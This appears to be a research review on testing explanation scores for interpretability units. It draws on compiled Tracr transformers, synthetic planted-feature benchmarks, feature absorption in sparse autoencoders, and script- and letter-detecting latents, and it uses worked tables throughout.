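*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler for RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token. Some operations change each value separately, as a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do. Others select a set of positions and average a variable over them, as attention layers do.

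Their main example computes how much of the text so far consists of the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line sets `is_x` to 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions. On the text "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. At the third token, the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, and the full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

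Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It represents the program as a graph of operations, then works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-built designs, and assigns the blocks to layers. Next it lays out the list of numbers the model will carry for each token, giving each variable its own dimensions. Finally, it combines the blocks into weight matrices.

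No two variables share a dimension, so a researcher can read any of them directly. The compiled model for this program represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, and the other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each of these two is an ordinary unit, with one number per token and a known meaning.

### Scoring labels for one unit

Take the `frac_prevs` unit. Its correct label is "the fraction of tokens so far, including this one, that are 'x'". Two subtly wrong labels are "the number of 'x' tokens so far" and "whether this token is 'x'". If the scorer applies each label perfectly, it predicts these values on three short texts:

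| Text | Fraction so far (true activations) | Number so far | This token is "x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| xacx | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| axxc | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| bcab | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The next table gives the simulation correlation over all twelve tokens and over the first text alone. It also gives balanced accuracy when the scorer predicts only whether the unit is active, either on each token (similar to fuzzing) or anywhere in each text (as in detection). The last row uses a stricter reading of the correct label.

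| Label | Correlation, three texts | Correlation, "xacx" only | Balanced accuracy, tokens | Balanced accuracy, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction so far, including this token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number so far | 0.76 | −0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| This token is "x" | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Fraction of earlier tokens only | 0.40 | −0.65 | 0.86 | 1 |

Simulation ranks the correct label first. Detection can't distinguish it from either wrong label on any text, because all three predict some activity when the text contains an "x" and none otherwise. Judging tokens one at a time shows that "this token is 'x'" is wrong, but it doesn't rule out the count, which is above zero exactly when the fraction is. The feature's meaning depends on how strongly it activates, which a yes-or-no task doesn't measure.

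Correlation can also fail to distinguish the count from the fraction if all the scored tokens are at the same position. At the $n$th token, the count is always $n$ times the fraction, and correlation ignores scale. A tester who scored only the last token of equal-length texts would therefore get a correlation of exactly 1 for both labels.

The last row shows how much a label's score can depend on its wording. Lindner and colleagues describe the program as computing the fraction of previous "x" tokens. A scorer that took "previous" literally would leave out the current token, and the label would score 0.40, less than either wrong label. Compiling a program determines what the unit computes, but someone still has to describe it in words, and a carelessly worded correct label can score below a wrong one because of its wording rather than a flaw in the scoring method.

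Any compiled program with several related variables also provides near misses, because the correct label for one unit is a plausible wrong label for another. For example, the label "fraction so far" would get 0.74 on the `is_x` unit in the same model, since correlation is symmetric.

The example is easier than real practice in that its units are active often. If the four letters are equally common, the `frac_prevs` unit is active on about 49 per cent of the tokens in texts four letters long, and `is_x` on 25 per cent. Balanced accuracy does worst on rare features, so a useful test would need texts in which "x" seldom appears.

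### What researchers have used compiled models for

No published work seems to have computed simulation, detection or fuzzing scores on compiled models. Researchers have mostly used compiled models to check methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compiled four programs, including the one above, and its method identified their circuits with a perfect area under the ROC curve of 1.0.

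Writing RASP programs by hand is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) used language models to write some of the 121 checked programs in *TracrBench*, a dataset that also includes the programs' weights. GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so people wrote the rest.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained a model to translate the weights back into code. On new programs, 26 per cent of its answers matched the original exactly, but 73 per cent computed the same outputs. In one case, the original took the absolute value of a variable, while the model's version replaced negative values with zero. Both were correct because the variable was never negative.

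Programs with different code often give the same outputs. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5 per cent duplicated another program's code. Someone testing explanation scores would face the same problem, because a description that differs from the planted one may be equally true of the unit. Before counting that description as wrong, the tester has to find an input for which the two lead to different predictions.

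### Language models as explainers of compiled components

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing explanation scores. Khan and colleagues wrote reference descriptions for 163 components in 84 small transformers and had language models explain the same components. Each component is a whole attention head or MLP layer. The transformers come from InterpBench, a collection of compiled models retrained so that their weights look more like those of ordinary models. The full collection has 86 programs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Khan and colleagues left out two that concern a well-known circuit, because the agents might have remembered the published answer.

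The agent records a component's activations, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by altering those activations and watching the output. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the agent's final description with the reference and mark it wrong, partly correct or correct. Both also serve as agents, so they sometimes grade their own work. Only the lower of the two marks counts, which reduces any bias towards their own answers. The agent also assigns the component to one of five categories and describes the whole task.

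| Agent's model | Category correct | Description quality (0 to 1) | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The category figures are less impressive than they look, because a rule that called every MLP layer a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64 per cent, without using any activations. Qwen's 67 per cent is barely higher, which fits with its poor descriptions.

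These marks depend on the answer key, so they measure explainers and don't directly test scores that have to work without one. But the agent's own test of its proposal does work without the key, and it serves much the same purpose as an explanation score. When Khan and colleagues removed this step, description quality fell by 0.07 for Claude and 0.06 for Gemini, but by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Human raters judged that GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests of the four models, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded. Checking therefore brought a modest gain, which probably depended on whether the check ran.

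The 163 reference descriptions could support a proper ranking test, with the agents' partly correct answers as realistic wrong labels. But a component outputs a list of numbers for each token, while an explanation score needs a single number. The component that computes `is_x` is easy to reduce to one number. Its outputs for "x" and for other letters lie about 2.65 apart, while its outputs for the other letters lie within 0.07 of each other, so one direction captures nearly everything it does. Components that combine several variables may be harder to reduce to one direction.

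### How far compiled models resemble trained ones

Lindner and colleagues advise treating evaluations on compiled models as "a minimum bar", because such models are simpler and tidier than trained ones. A method could succeed on a compiled model only because every variable sits in its own dimension, which almost never happens in a trained network.

Making a compiled model more realistic can change what its units mean, so the known labels no longer apply. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that squeezes the model's variables into fewer dimensions. The `frac_prevs` model went from 14 dimensions to six and performed essentially as well. A model that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original model used a separate dimension for each place in the sorted order, while the compressed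 one used a single number. A label such as "this token belongs in third place" therefore describes a unit in the original but no unit in the compressed version. InterpBench's retraining is meant to prevent such changes by requiring interventions on the retrained model to have the same effects as on the compiled one.

Results may not carry over to trained models even when the answer key is correct. Khan and colleagues also ran three of their agents on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Human raters judged that Claude described eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the retrained compiled models. Gemini tended to treat signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it. The sample is small, and the researchers had to work out the reference answers themselves, but Gemini's fall from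 first place to last is hard to explain by chance alone.

### Toy models with planted directions

A toy model of this kind has no program and reads no input. It generates activations from a recipe, so that researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on them and check whether it finds what they planted. Most earlier toy models had only a handful of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and each activation is

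$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of the feature in that sample, usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. On average about 34 features are active at once. The commonest is active in up to 40 per cent of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000.

To draw a sample, the software first selects which features are active, allowing some to occur together more often than chance. It then applies a hierarchy in which two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, much as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog, and two features with the same parent are never active together. Finally, the software draws a strength for each active feature and adds up the directions, giving the autoencoder only the sum.

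Unlike compiled models, these toy models have rare features and a ready supply of labels that are too broad. Suppose one feature is active in 0.2 per cent of samples and its parent in 1 per cent. Scoring the parent's activity as a label for the child gives an F1 of 0.33 but a balanced accuracy of 0.996. This comparison needs no written labels, because the recipe records which features are active in every sample. It could test scoring formulas, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with WordNet categories, but it can't test a language model that reads a label.

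### Why label scores could not join the audit

Chanin (2026) ran into this limit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which examines six metrics from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. For three of the metrics, he could use SynthSAEBench to check whether autoencoders that recovered the planted features better also scored better. He had to leave out the label score because it requires natural-language text. A planted direction is a random list of numbers, and a sample is a sum of such lists, so the explainer would have no text to read and no property to name. He also left out a metric for editing facts because it needs a real language model to intervene on.

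He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the average cosine similarity of the latents to their matched planted directions. The control rows use planted features too rare for an autoencoder of this size to represent, so a good metric should show little correlation there.

| Metric | Fewest latents | More | Most |
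|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single features, control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing trains a classifier for some property using only a few latents, here 1, 4 or 16, and it did reasonably well. The other two metrics switch off 10, 100 or 500 latents. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether this damages a classifier for one class without damaging those for similar classes. At the standard setting of 10 latents, its score had no relation to how well the autoencoder matched the planted features, and it tracked the control features better than the ones it should have tracked.

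The spurious correlation removal metric uses a classifier trained on data where two attributes always occur together. It measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted attribute are switched off. Chanin included an ideal autoencoder that returns the planted features exactly, but at the standard setting it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. This is the same kind of failure as a wrong label outscoring the correct one, and it could be detected only because the features were planted.

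The audit measured how stable label scores are. Five runs with different random seeds on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B gave an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. But on four similar autoencoders that differed in a single setting, seven of 34 measures could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and the label score was not one of them.

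Chanin also shuffled the directions that the latents of another Gemma autoencoder write back into the network, without changing when each latent is active. The label score was 0.790 before and after. This is correct for a score that measures only how well a label predicts which inputs activate a latent, but it means the score can't show whether the latent's direction is related to its label.

### When a latent matches no planted feature

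Attaching words to the planted features would not be enough if the test is to use trained latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, so it could have recovered the planted features. They then measured the cosine similarity between each planted feature's direction and that of its most similar latent.

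When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. In one of these, BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents in every sample, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

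The researchers then let the features' frequencies vary widely, as they do in real networks. All four designs now explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A tester who kept only the latents that matched a planted feature would therefore have mostly common features, on which even weak scoring formulas do fairly well.

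This setting is harsh and unusual because it has 32 features for every dimension, all switching on independently. Results on SynthSAEBench are better, but they vary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka design, which trains nested groups of latents, matched the planted features best. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.64 for TopK when each used 20 latents at a time. The two groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But because their results disagree, a tester has to check every latent against the planted features rather than rely on a design's reputation.

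Planted labels may also be inexact when a latent only partly matches its planted feature. In the best autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, the average F1 between each latent's activity and that of its closest planted feature was about 0.88. If absorption stops a "dog" latent from activating on golden retrievers, the planted label is slightly too broad, and a score that ranked "dogs other than golden retrievers" higher would be correct.

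Testing without the autoencoder removes this second obstacle. The planted strength $c_i$ is one number per sample, so it can serve as the unit. Projecting the activation onto $d_i$ is less reliable. In SynthSAEBench, the other active features add noise to the projection with a standard deviation of roughly 1, while a rare feature adds about 4. With a cut-off of 2, the projection would be active in about 2 per cent of the samples that lack the feature. For a feature present in one sample in 1,000, that comes to more than 20 false activations for every true one. Classifiers trained on the known answers do much better, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

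### Giving planted features words

Models trained on board games can provide features that a program can check and a person can name. Chanin cites Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who evaluated autoencoders against the board states of Othello and chess. The model reads a list of moves, and software can replay the game to determine whether, say, there is a knight on f3. If a unit responds to a knight of either colour on f3, the label "there is a piece on f3" is too broad and "there is a white knight on f3" is too narrow. However, the scorer also has to follow the game from the moves. If it gets the knight's position wrong, the correct label will score badly even if the formula is sound.

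A toy model could also take its features from real text. A program would mark which of several thousand checkable properties each token in a corpus has, such as being a month or being a month from the first half of the year. Each property would have a planted direction, and a token's activation would be the sum of the directions for its properties. Every sample would then come from a real passage, every feature would have a known label, and broader properties could serve as wrong labels for narrower ones. Researchers could also add the directions to a real language model's activations, which would provide more realistic interference than random vectors. The features would still be limited to properties that a program can recognise, which excludes most of the abstract ones that people hope to find in large models.

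Compiled models may need the least extra work, because Tracr doesn't require tokens to be single letters. One program that Khan and colleagues used reads English words and marks each one as spam or not spam, using a list of keywords that includes "offer" and "free". The unit that detects these keywords has an exact definition, so any advertising word missing from the list would show that the label "words common in advertising" is wrong.

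## What do token, letter and script detectors in language models show?

Some latents in ordinary trained models respond to things a short program can detect, such as Arabic characters or words that begin with S. Checks with such programs have mostly confirmed the obvious labels but have also shown that many are slightly wrong. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether explanation scores rank the correct label for such a latent above a subtly wrong one. Worked examples suggest that common scores would often fail to reject labels that are too broad, such as "non-Latin script" for a latent that responds only to Arabic script.

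### How a program confirmed an Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a one-layer language model. One latent responds to Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic letters in a few blocks of numbers, so a program can recognise the letters from their numbers alone.

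The program estimates how much likelier a string $s$ is in Arabic-script text than in text generally:

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The program sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character comes from the Arabic blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ if any character doesn't. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, so an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens. For these partial characters, the program uses the share of the token's occurrences in real text that belong to Arabic script. Each token gets the highest score among the strings that end with it, and counts as Arabic if that score is above zero.

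By this standard, 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent are in Arabic script, about 620 times the script's share of the text. The figure is 25 per cent where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation is above 5.

The latent is not active on all Arabic script. In one set of examples, it was inactive on five instances of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where a different Arabic-script latent was active instead. When a letter is split in two, the first latent is usually active only on the second part. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's yes-or-no answer. For a feature this rare, the share of Arabic-script tokens that activate the latent is at least the square of the correlation, or about 55 per cent.

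Bricken and colleagues also tested how the latent affects the model's output. It raises the probability of Arabic characters, and switching it off made the model worse at predicting them. When the researchers fixed it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the new text matched the label. They looked for an equivalent neuron and found none. The neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

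This is strong evidence against an unrelated meaning, but weaker evidence against a similar one. For example, the output tests can't distinguish "Arabic script" from "Arabic language", because we would expect Arabic characters under either label.

### What the check leaves open

The program classifies three quarters of the tokens that barely activate the latent as non-Arabic. Some of these may be mistakes, since the program counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. In other cases, the latent may really be activating on non-Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent whose direction is slightly off would behave inconsistently at low activations, and that weak activations could also reflect a second meaning. They argue that weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the model's output. That is reasonable for understanding the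 model, but detection counts a text as active however weak the activation is.

The same researchers checked three other latents with programs, and the agreement varied widely:

| Latent | What the program looks for | Correlation | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | Strings of A, C, G and T | 0.80 | The program misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | Unicode blocks | 0.74 | The latent skips "al-" and the first part of split letters |
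| Hebrew script | Unicode blocks | 0.55 | Another latent responds to the first part of split letters |
| Base64 | Strings of the 64 characters it uses | 0.38 | The program includes hexadecimal, which has its own latent |

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. The DNA latent was right in nearly all the examples where it and the program disagreed, so that program would make a poor answer key.

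Script detectors are the safest choice for a test because Unicode defines scripts exactly, but explainer models can still label them differently. Neuronpedia lists a latent in GPT-2 small that one model labelled "Arabic characters" and an older model labelled as mixed symbols, possibly from an encoding error. GPT-2 splits Arabic letters into pieces that can print as symbols such as "Ø" and "Ù", so the older model's label describes how the tokens look. A scorer given the same symbols might rate that label higher.

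### Four labels for one script

Suppose a unit is active on a text exactly when the text contains Arabic script. The table shows which texts each label covers.

| Text | Arabic script (correct) | Arabic language | Middle Eastern languages | Non-Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Persian | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Urdu | yes | no | no | yes |
| Hebrew | no | no | yes | yes |
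| Russian | no | no | no | yes |
| English | no | no | no | no |
| Arabic in Latin letters | no | yes | yes | no |

Persian rules out the wrong label "Arabic language" but not the other two, "Middle Eastern languages" and "non-Latin script". Hebrew rules out both of those, while Russian rules out only "non-Latin script". Urdu is mainly a language of South Asia, so it also counts against "Middle Eastern languages", although a scorer might still classify it as Middle Eastern.

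These wrong labels are realistic because some parts of language models respond more broadly. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) identified attention heads that control which script a model writes in. Heads found using Arabic could also switch the script of Russian output, so "Arabic script" would be too narrow a label for them. A latent that seems to detect a language may also depend on its script. When *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) rewrote text in languages such as Urdu and Russian in Latin letters, the latents associated with each language were mostly different from those for its usual script.

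### How often a sample contains the right texts

Bricken and colleagues measured the 0.13 per cent frequency, but the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that out of every 100,000 texts in a large corpus, 90 are in Arabic, 30 in Persian, 10 in Urdu, 50 in Hebrew, 820 in Russian or another language with a non-Latin script, and the rest in English. Suppose also that the scorer applies every label perfectly and that the three languages in Arabic script activate the unit equally strongly.

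The last two columns give the chance that a sample includes at least one text on which the wrong label fails. The simulation sample has five strongly activating texts and five random ones, as in Cunningham and colleagues' procedure. The detection sample has 50 active texts and 20 inactive ones, as in EleutherAI's procedure.

| Wrong label | Balanced accuracy, whole corpus | F1, whole corpus | Simulation sample | Detection sample |
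|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic language | 0.85 | 0.82 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Middle Eastern languages | 0.96 | 0.80 | 33% | 98% |
| Non-Latin script | 0.996 | 0.23 | 4% | 16% |

The label "non-Latin script" is wrong for 87 per cent of the texts it covers, yet it has the highest balanced accuracy of the three labels, and its error is the hardest to detect. The active texts include Persian and Urdu, but Hebrew and Russian texts appear only if they are drawn at random. If one Hebrew or Russian text is among the 20 inactive texts, the label still scores 0.975.

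If the tester instead chooses ten texts each in Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Hebrew, Russian and English, the correct label has a balanced accuracy of 1 and each of the three wrong labels has 0.67.

A real latent's weak activations could make the wrong label score higher than the right one. Bricken and colleagues report that their Hebrew latent is weakly active on other things, especially other non-Latin scripts. Suppose 19 per cent of the texts that activate an Arabic-script latent contain no Arabic script, and half of those contain another non-Latin script. Balanced accuracy over the whole corpus would then be about 0.90 for "Arabic script" and about 0.95 for "non-Latin script". F1 would still be much higher for "Arabic script", at 0.90 against 0.25. Counting only strong activations would also put the right label ahead, but the tester would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the scores.

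### Labels tested in Serbian

The nearest published study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), checks labels across several languages and scripts but does not test explanation scores. It used Serbian because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other without changing anything else. The study ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B.

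Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose Neuronpedia labels described the content rather than the language. If those labels are right, the latents should also be active on Serbian versions of the sentence. But they failed to activate on Serbian up to four times as often as on reworded English. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often on Serbian written in Cyrillic as on the same wording in Latin script.

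Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper limit, because the study selected only latents that worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The study also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active only on an earlier word counted as a miss.

A label that names only the topic is too broad if the latent often fails to activate on that topic in Serbian. A score computed mostly on English text would not reveal this.

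The study also found that, of the latents active on either the Cyrillic or the Latin version of a Serbian sentence, 73 per cent on average were active on both, far more than one would expect if latents were tied to scripts. Karne points out that Latin-letter versions of languages such as Hindi are largely artificial, so they rarely appear in training data. The low overlap in experiments using those versions may therefore reflect unfamiliar text as well as a different script.

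### One token, but only in some contexts

Many single-token latents, which should be the easiest kind to label, respond to their token only in some contexts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that activates strongly only on apostrophes but ignores some of them. Switching it off mainly makes the model less likely to predict "s", so the latent may track possessives and contractions more than the character itself. In one of their larger autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics, so the label "the" is too broad for each of them.

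A simple count can sometimes rule out a label. Neuronpedia gives three labels for one latent in Gemma 2 2B, including "words starting with S" and one about the token "S" before punctuation. The latent is active on 0.183 per cent of tokens. Roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the words in English text begin with S, so the latent can be active on only a few per cent of them. The label about the token "S" is more plausible, and a program could check it by listing the tokens that activate the latent and the characters that follow them.

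Research on proteins suggests a way to test the context separately. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, much as a text is a chain of tokens. Many labels named an amino acid and a context, such as a place where the protein binds zinc, and they wrote programs to check both parts. The amino acid was right for all 17 latents they examined, but they confirmed the context for only 11 of the 16 latents where they could test it.

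The context test compared only positions with the same amino acid, so getting the amino acid right couldn't help. The separate odd-one-out test had no such control. A language model found the odd example 34.3 per cent of the time, and a rule based only on the amino acids found it 36.3 per cent of the time. For a latent that responds to "the" in mathematics, the equivalent control is to use texts that contain "the" in other settings and don't activate the latent.

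### First letters and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letter of a word. They gave a model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word (here, "dog"). For each letter, they then found the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. The correct answers are certain because a program can read the first letter of each word.

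In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though a probe for the first letter works on that word and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 activates, as it does on other forms of "short". Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching latent 1085 off had a large effect on the model's answer about the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

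This is absorption, a term that Chanin and colleagues introduced. It happens because an autoencoder's training penalises the total activation of its latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $d_0$ and $d_1$, each of length 1, and the word "short" requires $d_0 + d_1$. With a separate latent for each, both have an activation of 1 and the penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent with the combined direction gives exactly the same result:

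$$d_0 + d_1 = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{d_0 + d_1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A single latent that encodes both "short" and "starts with S" has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so using it in place of two separate latents lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Training therefore favours leaving the "starts with S" latent off whenever "short" appears. In a toy model with four planted features, this happened when one feature could occur only alongside another, but not when all four occurred independently.

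The obvious label for latent 6510, "words that start with S", is slightly too broad. The obvious label for latent 1085, "the word 'short'", correctly describes what activates it but leaves out the information about the first letter that it passes on. A score based only on activations can't detect that omission.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more absorption in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active at once. Their measure requires one latent to have a much larger effect than any other, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a revised measure based on how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends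 the test from letters to families of concepts.

Latents can also divide a letter more neatly, by case. One autoencoder had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, so "starts with L" was too broad a label for either. The lowercase latent was active on "la" in the middle of the Croatian word "naplaćuje", so its label should refer to tokens that start with L, not words.

### Would detection or simulation notice?

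The answer depends on how many words the latent skips. The next table compares a latent that skips only "short" with one that skips 32 per cent of S-words. An F1 of 0.81 would imply the 32 per cent figure if skipped words were latent 6510's only errors. The calculation assumes that the scorer makes no mistakes and uses illustrative frequencies, with 6.5 per cent of all words beginning with S and 0.02 per cent being "short".

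| Task | Chance that "short" is in the sample and exposes the error | Score for "starts with S" if the latent skips 32% of S-words |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 20 inactive texts of 25 words | 10% | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing, 20 inactive items with two marked words each | 1% | 0.98 |
| Simulation, 640 words of ordinary text | 12% | 0.82 |

The last column gives balanced accuracy for detection and fuzzing, and correlation for simulation. None of the three tasks is likely to reveal that the latent skips "short". Even if the latent skips a third of S-words, the fuzzing score hardly changes, because only about 2 per cent of the inactive words begin with S. Detection is better at revealing skipped words because each inactive text has 25 words, any of which might be a skipped S-word.

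Most researchers would still consider scores of 0.79 and 0.82 good. But the scores wouldn't show whether the label was too broad or the scorer had made mistakes. They also wouldn't help researchers write a better label, since the skipped words seem arbitrary and a complete list of exceptions could be very long.

Real scores also show little connection with these gaps. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between a latent's explanation score and how reliably it activates on text similar to its examples. Scores can also vary greatly by task. Paulo and colleagues report a label that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) measures detection and fuzzing scores as well as first-letter absorption, but as separate evaluations. A more useful comparison would score "starts with S" and a version that lists the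 exceptions on the same latent.

### Labels in a structured language

Ordinary English makes some of these errors hard to see. "The word 'color'" might or might not include "colors", for example. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small formal language for labels, with three basic parts:

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | An exact string | "color" |
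| `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of a word | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | Things in a category | "red", "blue" |

A label can put these parts in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a time followed by "p.m.". The language can state a single-token label exactly, but it has no part for a first letter or a script. Those would have to be fields, which depend on a model's judgment, so an ordinary regular expression would define them better.

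Boggust and colleagues compared these labels with plain-language ones on 100 latents per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored both kinds. These are average scores against the stronger of two plain-language methods:

| Autoencoder | Label | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Plain | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| | Structured | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
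| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | Plain | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| | Structured | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | Plain | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| | Structured | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The researchers describe structured and plain-language labels as equally accurate. This is fair for clarity but overstates how well the structured labels did on the other measures. The structured labels generally scored higher than the weaker plain-language method on clarity, and similarly on detection and fuzzing.

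One possible reason for the lower scores is that GPT-4o-mini had only a brief introduction to the new language and sometimes misread it. Another is that the structured labels are narrower. Boggust and colleagues note that detection, fuzzing and purity give high scores to labels that are slightly too broad, while clarity gives high scores to labels that are slightly too narrow. Without known labels, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

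Structured labels were more consistent than plain-language ones. When the explainer was given different examples from the same latent, it produced an identical label 33.6 per cent of the time with the structured method, compared with 12.2 and 0 per cent with the two plain-language methods. This makes the structured labels more reliable but does not show that they are more valid.

Boggust and colleagues also ran a study with 24 AI experts, which comes closer to testing subtle errors. Each person read labels for several latents and, for each latent, wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers measured the difference between the highest activation on the matching phrases and the activation on the near miss. Structured labels did as well as or better than plain-language ones for nine of the 12 latents. One person took the plain label for times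 in the "p.m." format to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". But plain language worked better for a latent that responds to days of the week within full sentences, because the structured label led people to write a single word such as "Monday".

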